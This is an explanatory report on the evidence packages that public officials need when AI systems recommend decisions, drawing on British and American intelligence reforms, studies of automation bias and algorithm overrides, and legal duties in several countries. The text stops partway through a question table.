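# What public officials need to see when an AI system recommends a decision

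## Officials, AI recommendations and evidence packages

Public officials increasingly make decisions on the advice of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI recommendation is an option, score or ranked list that a system offers and a person may accept or reject. Whoever accepts it remains answerable for the result, but the recommendation alone gives them very little with which to justify the decision. An evidence package is the material that an official receives with the recommendation. It covers the advice's sources and uncertainty, the alternatives, any conflicting signals and the consequences of acting on the advice. Much of the idea comes from intelligence analysis, where advisers have long had to brief ministers and commanders using information that is incomplete and sometimes false.

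### Recommendations and automated decisions

A risk score is the most compact kind of AI recommendation. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial might see a number from 1 to 10, where 10 marks the defendants the system estimates are most likely to miss a court date. A ranked list puts many cases or options in order. A city's food-safety office, for example, might first inspect the restaurants at the top of a model's list. A briefing from a language model (a system that generates text) is harder to recognise as a recommendation. A minister might ask for two pages on forty reports about a border dispute and get a fluent summary with a proposed response in the last paragraph. What the summary includes and leaves out has already narrowed the minister's choice.

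Officials sometimes do not know that AI contributed to a recommendation. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied this problem for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. They use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. Analysts normally combine this material with other information before it reaches a minister, so the minister may not see that AI contributed to the conclusion. Hughes and colleagues therefore asked for official guidance on when an assessment should disclose the use of AI.

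A fully automated decision takes effect without anyone's approval. Software that stops a benefit payment because two databases disagree has made such a decision, whereas software that flags the mismatch to a caseworker, who chooses whether to stop the payment, has made a recommendation. This distinction holds only if the caseworker can really say no. A caseworker who has ninety seconds per file and can't see the underlying records will approve nearly everything, which makes the decision effectively automated. An evidence package is one way to make rejection a real option, but it doesn't help an official who has no time to read it.

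### Accountability and reliance

An accountable official is the person who has legal authority to decide and must give reasons for the decision to a court, legislature, inquiry or the public. The exact legal duties vary by country and type of decision. Others, such as the engineers who built the model and the analysts who interpreted its output, also shape the outcome but lack the authority to decide. The term is narrower than Hughes and colleagues' "strategic decision-maker", which includes anyone whose contribution materially affects the outcome.

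Someone other than the deciding official can be responsible for the AI's technical quality. Hughes and colleagues found that in British intelligence, the body that produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it. This is sensible, since few ministers could do that evaluation themselves. But ministers still need to know what the evaluation showed, because telling an inquiry only that the analysts had checked the AI would be a weak answer.

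Officials can over-rely on an AI system by accepting a wrong recommendation, or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. An evidence package that only makes officials more suspicious will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, which may be no improvement. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it, is a common explanation for over-reliance. But an official who has seen only the recommendation may accept a wrong answer without any bias, because they have nothing to check it against.

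Hughes and colleagues give hypothetical examples of how both errors might arise. A decision-maker who first reads an AI-enriched report of an imminent attack may still feel threatened after human analysts suggest that the risk is lower. Another may dismiss a sound output because a different AI system recently failed in a well-publicised case. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, and on a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior British officials responded to fictitious AI outputs about election security. Decision-makers were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to establish causes, and they trusted its output more when other, interpretable sources corroborated it. The groups were small and the officials in the exercise knew that researchers were watching, so the results are better evidence of what officials ask for than of how often they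 make mistakes.

### The parts of an evidence package

The part on sources should show an official which data, reports and models the recommendation depends on, and how reliable and recent they are. The part on uncertainty gives the probability, meaning how likely an event or statement is judged to be, and separately the analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis for that judgement is. The part on alternatives lists the options that the system ranked lower or left out, with the reasons for rejecting them. The package should also report conflicting signals, which are sources, models or expert judgements that point to a different conclusion from the recommendation, even when the analysts think them mistaken. The part on consequences describes the likely results of each option, including the results if the forecast turns out wrong.

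Intelligence services have already adopted versions of these parts as formal requirements, after failures in which doubts were written down but did not reach the people who needed them.

### How caveats were lost over Iraq

The best-documented failure comes from British intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) produced the agreed intelligence assessments for ministers, and its papers opened with "Key Judgements", a front-page list of the main conclusions. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, was published sixteen months after the invasion of Iraq. It found cases in which the Key Judgements omitted qualifications about the limits of the intelligence, even though these appeared elsewhere in the same paper.

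The JIC's conventions made this easy to miss. Its papers did not normally state a degree of confidence or include minority hypotheses, so it had to express doubt through its choice of verb. Butler's committee observed that a busy or untrained reader might not notice the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows". Witnesses explained the practice by saying that ministers got no help from papers that weighed both sides without reaching a conclusion. The committee accepted that the JIC should reach conclusions where the evidence allowed, and recommended stating any significant limits of the intelligence alongside them.

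The dossier on Iraq's weapons that the government published for Parliament and the public in September 2002 left out more caveats. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that would have needed substantial re-engineering before they could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The JIC omitted the need for re-engineering when it transferred its judgements to the dossier, which strengthened the impression of a nuclear programme. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found no evidence of deliberate distortion in the JIC's assessments, and recorded strenuous efforts to keep each statement in the dossier within the JIC's judgements. The overall impression was still too firm, even though the individual statements were defensible.

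The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, who had also sat on Butler's committee, reported in 2016 and was more direct about what the Prime Minister should have been told. It found that the JIC should have made clear to Tony Blair that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons, or that work on nuclear weapons continued. The inquiry also found that neither the JIC nor the policy officials had ever examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have such weapons. They took Iraq's statement that it had none as further evidence of concealment.

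Better caveats would not have fixed the failure to test the hypothesis. A minister could have read an accurate statement of confidence beside every judgement and still not have seen the explanation that turned out to be largely correct. An evidence package therefore needs alternative explanations and conflicting signals as well as a note on uncertainty. The Iraq Inquiry also said that, in any future public use of intelligence, the people who assess the evidence should be separate from those who argue for a policy, and documents should keep facts separate from opinion and belief.

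British practice changed in the meantime. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), a paper on carrying out Butler's conclusions, announced a standing team to challenge JIC assessments and a confidential guide to remind readers of the limits of intelligence. It also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to advise on methods and training across government. The simplest reform changed the layout of assessments. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* includes testimony from Sir John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman at the time of the dossier, that since Butler the front page of every assessment had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Someone who read only the conclusions would still see the caveats next to them.

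### The American standard

The United States has put similar requirements into a single directive. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, is the formal name of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive replaced a version from 2007, and the Director approved the standards again in June 2023. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which ask analysts to:

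1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, for which the directive sets a scale of probability terms;
3. separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the analysis matters to its reader and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
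7. explain whether and why their judgements have changed;
8. make judgements that are as accurate as possible;
9. use visual material where it helps.

Under these headings, analysts should explain which sources matter most to the key judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain how the judgement would change if the assumption were false. They should pay particular attention to alternatives when an unlikely event would do great harm. Conflicting signals have no heading of their own, but analysts must acknowledge significant contrary information and tell readers about significant disagreements, such as those between agencies.

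ICD 203 needs some additions before it can be applied to AI recommendations. The U.S. Intelligence Community states that it makes no policy recommendations, so its analysts only assess what is happening and what may happen next. The directive uses "alternatives" to mean rival explanations and possible futures, and it offers little guidance on comparing courses of action. When an AI system recommends an action, the official also needs to see the alternative actions and the harm each option might cause.

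The standards have also drawn criticism from within the profession. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* points out that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth among the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, and that some readers may conclude it is not a primary concern. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, since all nine standards bind analysts. But it is reasonable to worry that a package could satisfy every requirement about sources and uncertainty and still not help the person deciding.

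ICD 203 remains the reference point as the agencies adopt AI. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* sets rules on unlawful discrimination by AI systems but leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (March 2026) reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up adoption.

### The flood example

The running example is a flood decision with invented details and figures. An official has authority to order an evacuation. An AI system estimates a 30% chance of a serious flood and ranks three options. The options are to evacuate now (A), prepare and decide in six hours (B), or do nothing (C).

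The table gives the loss from each option in common units of harm, so that different kinds of damage can be compared. Higher numbers are worse.

| AI's rank | Option | Loss if there is a serious flood | Loss if there is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: evacuate now | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | B: prepare and decide in six hours | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C: do nothing | 20 | 0 |

Evacuation carries a loss of 2 even if no flood comes, because moving people out of their homes does some harm. Doing nothing carries no loss if the area stays dry and a loss of 20 if it floods.

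## What a ranked recommendation leaves out

The AI system in the flood example ranks evacuation first because it has the lowest expected loss. An option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, with each loss weighted by its probability. At a 30% chance of a serious flood, the invented figures give:

- A (evacuate now): 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6
- B (prepare and decide in six hours): 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.35
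- C (do nothing): 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6.0

The order A, B, C is correct for these figures, but an official who receives only the order cannot work out any of the figures from it.

### What the order hides

The order doesn't show how far apart the options are. A beats B by 0.75 and B beats C by 2.65, so first and second place are much closer than second and third. The order also doesn't show the probability it is based on. It would be the same at 25% and at 90%, though the case for evacuating would be far stronger at 90%.

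| Option | Expected loss at 25% | At 30% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evacuate now | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| B: prepare and decide in six hours | 2.88 | 3.35 | 9.05 |
| C: do nothing | 5.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |

An official who knew the estimate was 25% might ask for another reading of the river gauges before moving anyone, because B ranks above A once the chance falls below 20%. The ranking depends just as much on how someone weighed the harms, so a higher figure for the harm of a needless evacuation could also put B first.

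Some omissions would remain even if the system showed all its arithmetic. Moving only the residents of a riverside care home might have a lower expected loss than any of the three options, but the official cannot tell from the list whether anyone considered it. And if the only road out of town closed an hour ago and the system's data are older than that, its loss figure for evacuation is wrong, and the ranking may be too.

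Real systems have similar gaps. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a tool for child protection workers in a large Colorado county. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five workers decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the estimated chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The steps between scores were very uneven. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. The screen displayed the probability in one corner, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score.

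The tool also lacked the allegation itself, which in many cases was the most important fact. The text of new reports never reached the state servers on which the tool ran, so it relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. A child with no such history could score low even when the report contained a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. The score also estimated only the risk of removal from home, whereas the teams needed to know where an investigation would do the most good, and a child at high risk does not necessarily benefit from another visit.

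### When the order itself is uncertain

A ranking can also be wrong because the scores behind it are only estimates. In an invented example, the top two restaurants on a list for a city's food-safety inspectors have risk scores of 0.62 and 0.60. Each score has a standard error of 0.04, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the 0.02 gap between the scores is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.057, nearly three times the gap.

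If the errors also follow a normal distribution, and the inspectors know nothing else about the sites, the probability that the first site is truly riskier is only about 64%. Errors that tend to go in the same direction at both sites would partly cancel out when the sites are compared, making the order more reliable. Past inspection results could raise or lower the probability.

An inspector with time for one visit should still go to the first restaurant, because it is more likely to be the riskier of the two. If their risks are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The uncertainty matters more when someone has to justify the choice afterwards. If customers at the second restaurant fall ill, "the model ranked it lower" is a weak explanation, because that restaurant had a 36% chance of being the riskier one.

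With more than two sites, statisticians can attach a confidence set to each rank. This is a range of positions, built by a method that captures the true position in, say, 95% of repeated samples. *csranks* (2024), a paper about software for the statistical language R, describes a procedure that follows work by Mogstad and colleagues:

1. Estimate the difference between the site's score and every other site's score.
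2. Put a confidence interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence.
3. Count the sites that are clearly riskier and the sites that are clearly safer, meaning those whose interval excludes zero.
4. Rule out only the positions that these clear differences exclude.

Suppose the inspection list has four more sites, with scores of 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.38 and the same standard error. With a simple correction for making five comparisons, scores must differ by about 0.146 to count as clearly different. The top site is then clearly riskier than the last two but not clearly different from the other three, so its confidence set runs from first to fourth place. The software can also find confidence sets for the top few items on a list, which suits an inspector with a fixed number of visits. With time for two visits, the inspector would find that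 any of the top four sites could be among the two riskiest.

The procedure in *csranks* relies on approximations that improve as the sample grows. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) offers a method that also holds for small samples, and its first example uses independent normal scores with known errors, as in the inspection list. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) offers another small-sample method, for rankings built from counts, such as the support for political parties. Its confidence sets remain valid when two items are truly tied.

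None of these methods corrects a score that is wrong for some other reason. If the model learned from customer complaints, and customers in one district rarely complain, the sites there will look safer than they are, and their confidence sets will be in the wrong place too. Officials usually don't need to see the sets, only a note in the package that the data are insufficient to rank the first four sites against one another.

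### Whether officials simply defer

This would matter most if officials approved whatever came first on the list, and many people expect them to. The OECD warns that civil servants may develop automation bias as they use more AI. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that systems built to save time make officials more likely to defer to them and less able to notice errors.

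*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias. Participants, acting as school board members, chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told everyone that the score was 95% accurate, but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to follow.

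| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The researchers defined automation bias as following advice more often when it came from the algorithm than when it came from human experts, and they found none. The small differences in how often citizens followed each source could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants.

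The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch surname. The effect was no larger for the algorithm than for the consultants. The evidence for a surname effect is fairly weak (p = 0.04 on the planned one-sided test, 0.08 on a two-sided one).

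The civil servants in the third experiment did the reverse and dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often, by 5.0% to 8.3%. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. Those who had not known public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less willing to follow one.

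Officials therefore don't simply defer to a score, at least when they can see evidence that contradicts it. The experiments showed participants a written assessment next to the score, but an official given only a ranking has nothing to check it against. The results also don't show that participants were right to reject the score. About nine in ten overrode a prediction they had been told was 95% accurate. They may have relied on it too little, but the scenario was invented and had no correct answer to judge them against.

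Deference may also grow with experience, which could not be observed here because each participant made only one decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials who work with accurate systems for a long time may come to trust them more. Spatola reports experiments in which people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious mistakes.

Newer experiments also found little blind deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age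 and education who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The public barely reacted to the information about testing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about the same as the public. This figure probably overstates how much they under-relied on the AI. The total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

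Evidence from serving officials supports the same conclusion. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, covering 4,681 children over 17 months, in which the Colorado teams could see the risk score for some families and not for others. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, but having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often.

### The case for deferring to the system

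Officials who readily override an AI system create a different problem. If the system's recommendations are better on average than the officials' own judgements, overrides will do harm unless officials can tell when the system is wrong. A fuller evidence package might help them do that, but it also gives them more reasons to reject good advice. An official could use any caveat or dissenting report as an excuse to do what they already preferred.

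*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) provides the best evidence for this worry. It examined 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service. An algorithm predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommended either independent job search or a support programme, such as coaching or training. A caseworker then spoke to the jobseeker and made the decision, departing from the recommendation 13.5% of the time. Jobseekers chose a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so caseworkers who often overrode the algorithm saw much the same people as those who rarely did. This allowed Rambjer to estimate the effect of the overrides.

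The study used two benchmarks because the employment service had two aims. The benchmarks were a needs-based allocation, which gives programmes to the people least likely to find work by themselves, and an efficient allocation, which gives them to the people whose chances a programme would improve most. The caseworkers' deviations moved decisions further from both benchmarks.

Caseworkers were, on average, worse than the algorithm at identifying who needed help. The people they left to search independently were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than the people the algorithm would have chosen, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Deviating from the recommendations also made assignments less efficient. At the average rate of deviation, full-time employment within six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower than it would have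 been if caseworkers had followed every recommendation. The estimated effect after twelve months was smaller and not statistically significant, and some programmes may take longer than that to improve employment.

The algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Most caseworkers did worse than the algorithm, even though they had its recommendation and a conversation with the jobseeker. Rambjer also cites research on American judges, whose predictions became less accurate on average when they departed from algorithmic recommendations.

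A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments across many tasks and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone was better.

The Colorado trial had a more encouraging result. When teams could see the risk score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, with no change in the overall rate of investigation. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, though that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score spent more time on matters it did not cover, such as custody and recent changes in the family. The benefits came almost entirely from complex cases. Grimon and Mills think their findings fit the meta-analysis,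 because the workers had information that the algorithm lacked and knew what went into its score.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Colorado trial compared workers with and without an algorithm, whereas the Swedish study compared caseworkers who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone. An algorithm could help officials make better decisions in both places and still make better decisions alone in one of them. Letting the algorithm decide in Colorado was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills had to rely on simulation to estimate that workers and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone.

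Neither study tested an evidence package. The Swedish caseworkers saw only the recommended category, not the score behind it, so they could not tell a borderline recommendation from a strong one. Better information might have led them to override only the borderline ones, or it might have led to more bad overrides. The Swedish data cannot show which would have happened.

### The reply from accountability

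Officials remain answerable for their decisions even when the system advising them is very accurate. According to Rambjer, regulation requires a person to have the final say in most public-sector uses in the EU and the United States. That person can reasonably tell a court that the system is usually right, but only with evidence that it is right in similar cases. Spatola warns that policymakers may mistake a person's presence in the process for that person's judgement. An official who approves recommendations without knowing how the system produced them, or how often they are wrong, is present without exercising judgement.

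This is a good argument for giving officials the evidence, but it does not show that they should use it to override the system. A decision can be well explained and still be worse than the one the algorithm proposed. In Sweden, caseworkers' discretion kept some jobseekers out of work for longer. An official can defer to the system and still be accountable, provided they can say why deferring was sensible.

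For frequent decisions with measurable results, an agency can test whether its staff make better decisions than the system recommends. If they don't, the agency's head can tell them to follow the recommendation except in listed circumstances, and can take responsibility for that policy. This is much harder for the flood decision, because the official may face only one such choice in a career, so there is no long record of similar recommendations to check. Past accuracy at predicting floods would support the 30% estimate, but it would not show that someone had weighed the harm of evacuation correctly.

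Some disagreements with a system are also about aims. The Swedish algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, and Rambjer found that their job prospects did not justify so wide a gap. Caseworkers narrowed it to 15.3% and 12.7%, but their deviations from the recommendations lowered employment among natives and did not detectably change it among immigrants. Someone with the authority to decide should judge whether fairer access was worth the lower employment among natives, because a more accurate prediction would not settle that question.

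The Swedish records also suggest which overrides are easiest to defend. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation of help with job search. People allowed to search independently because they already had some work or were about to start a job were 23.5 percentage points more likely than the average jobseeker to be in full-time work within six months. Those allowed to do so because they had declined the help were 32 points less likely than average. A job that is about to start is a specific fact that the algorithm did not have and that a caseworker could cite.

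## Working out what the official must be able to answer

Before officials accept a recommendation, they need facts as specific as those that best justified the Swedish caseworkers' overrides. Preparing an evidence package therefore begins with listing the questions that a court, legislature or inquiry may later ask. The list determines what goes into the package and what can be left out when time is short.

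Some of these questions come from the law. English law is a useful starting point because its courts have spent fifty years working out how much a decision-maker must find out before deciding.

### The duty to inquire

The duty comes from a dispute over grammar schools, described in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026). The council in Tameside, in northern England, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which admit pupils of all abilities. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

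The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him in 1976. One of the judges, Lord Diplock, asked two questions:

1. Did the Secretary of State ask himself the right question? He had to decide whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. Whether its selection procedure was satisfactory was a different matter.
2. Did he take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it? He knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

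Both questions apply to the flood decision. Suppose the law allows an evacuation order only when there is a serious danger to life. The AI system ranked the options by total harm, which may include damage to property. Evacuation could have the lowest expected loss and still fail the legal test, for example if most of the harm would be to empty warehouses. An official who asked only which option was best would therefore be asking the wrong question. It would repeat the Secretary of State's mistake to know that the road out of town might flood but never ask whether residents could leave another way.

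### How much inquiry is enough

In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to look into and how far. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that the decision was irrational without it. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after a case from the 1940s.

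Claimants sometimes meet this standard. Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce (2023), in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, list several successful cases. Birmingham's council lost one because it used compulsory purchase powers on a house without inspecting the inside. The Home Office lost another after deciding that a man was not a victim of trafficking. An arresting officer had noted signs of trafficking in March 2016, but a police email that September was inconsistent with the officer's account. The court held that the Home Office could not rationally have thought it knew enough to decide, and that it should have dealt with the inconsistency. The duty to inquire can therefore require officials to follow up conflicting evidence.

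The duty is more demanding in some settings than in others. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have all the relevant information. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2025 ruling that suggests a heavier duty for some immigration detention decisions, where there is initial evidence that the person has a severe mental illness. A court would probably expect a lot of an official with broad powers to order an evacuation, though it would also consider how little time the official had.

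### Whether the duty extends to the AI system

Huq argues that officials who rely on an AI recommendation should examine the facts of the case and also ask whether the system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is. A flood model tested on wide lowland rivers, for instance, might be reliable there but unsuitable for a steep valley. How much officials need to ask would depend on the law they are applying and how heavily they rely on the system.

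Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding wherever AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough. Craig suggests that courts should examine decisions more closely when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that courts can already do this under the existing standard, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability may become so important that deciding without it would be irrational.

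The disagreement would matter if an official had checked the river gauges but never asked whether anyone had tested the model. On Huq's view, the official would lose in court only if no reasonable authority would have gone ahead without knowing. On Craig's view, a judge could look more closely at whether the official had done enough. Huq's approach is easier for courts to adopt because it needs no new standard. But Craig's worry is reasonable, because the judge in a 2021 case that Tomlinson and colleagues discuss called *Wednesbury* a "necessarily high test for a claimant", and courts may often see test results as merely desirable.

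English courts have had few chances to settle the matter. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a legal blog post, notes that more than five years passed between the courts' last two discussions of AI in public decision-making. The earlier one, *Bridges* (2020), gives Huq some support. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done all they reasonably could to check their facial recognition software for racial or gender bias. The ruling rested on equality law, not the *Tameside* duty, but it required a public body to look into the software itself.

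The difference between Huq and Craig matters little when preparing a package. A page on how the system was tested, and what it was not tested for, would help satisfy both, and staff can write it long before any flood.

Officials can catch some AI errors with an ordinary fact check. West Midlands Police banned Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*, the force's intelligence for the ban mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the fixture. It was one detail in a larger dossier, and an official review raised other concerns too, but the mistake damaged confidence in the force, and the chief constable retired.

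### The gap in Britain's safeguards

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, has given people rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them. They can get information about the decision, respond to it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These rights cover only decisions that use personal data and rely solely on automated processing. Huq points out that the rights do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome.

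Asylum decisions can fall into this gap. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, examines a Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officers who decide claims. In a pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate, and the lawyers found no detailed account of how the Home Office had measured this. They warn that the tool could filter out important facts. Applicants don't see the summaries, and the lawyers understood that applicants aren't told AI is used. Article 22C would not help these applicants if the officer was meaningfully involved in the decision.

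ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, says reviewers need the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision. It warns that automation bias, or output that nobody can interpret, can make a review meaningless. A good evidence package makes the official's involvement more meaningful, which helps to keep the decision outside Article 22C, but the person affected then has to rely more on general duties such as the duty to inquire.

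The flood decision is outside Article 22C because its forecast uses river data, not personal data. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a dedicated AI Act. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the committee worried that people may not know when AI has influenced a decision about them and so cannot challenge it.

### Rules in the EU, Canada and the United States

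The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including some that help authorities decide on benefits or asylum claims. A system that recommends evacuations is not clearly one of them. Article 13 requires suppliers to tell the organisations that use a system about its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its data. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. An accuracy figure for the whole system would not show the flood official how uncertain tonight's 30% is. Neither article requires anyone to present other options or conflicting evidence.

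These two articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. According to the law firm VdA, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

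Canada's federal rules cover much of what Article 22C leaves out. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that assist officials as well as to those that replace them. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that this includes systems that give an officer a recommendation, score or summary, even when the officer makes the final decision. Under the 2023 text, when a department using a higher-impact system refuses someone a benefit, it must explain the data and where they came from, the criteria, the system's output and the main reasons for the decision. The explanation does not have to cover rejected options or conflicting evidence.

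The government amended the directive in June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record every time an official overrides a system, that people review the recommendations of higher-impact systems for accuracy, and that explanations include how officers used the output. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions and excludes policy decisions. Provinces or municipalities usually issue evacuation orders, so the directive would rarely apply to a flood decision like the one in the example.

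In the United States, the main duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside decisions by federal agencies that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what this means in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after a federal agency dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts connect to its choice. It cannot ignore an important part of the problem or give reasons that contradict the evidence.

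Two parts of that ruling are directly relevant to an evidence package. The agency had doubts about automatic seatbelts but had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone, so the Court rejected its reasoning. The Court also said that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by stating that there is substantial uncertainty. It has to explain why the evidence it does have supports its choice. State and local officials, who order most American evacuations, are instead subject to state law, whose requirements vary.

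The table compares what each set of rules requires.

| Rules | Who gets the information | Sources | Uncertainty | Alternatives | Conflicting signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English duty to inquire | The decision-maker | If essential | If essential | If essential | If essential |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation using the system | Partly | For the system as a whole | No | No |
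| Canada's directive (2023 text) | The person affected | Yes | Not by name | No | No |
| US duty to give reasons | The public and the courts | Yes | Must explain the choice despite it | Obvious ones | Important contrary evidence |

None of these rules would require anyone to give the flood official a complete package of information. Under the EU's rules, the information goes to the organisation, and under Canada's it goes to the person affected. The English and American duties leave decision-makers to work out what they need. The American intelligence standard, ICD 203, comes closer, but it applies only to intelligence analysts.

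### A question sheet for the flood decision

An official with a few hours to decide cannot investigate how the AI system was built. But the answers to many of the questions barely change from one flood to the next, so staff can prepare them in advance. The sheet below separates these questions from those that have to be answered at the time of the decision.

| Question | Prepared in advance | Checked at the time |
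|---|---|---|
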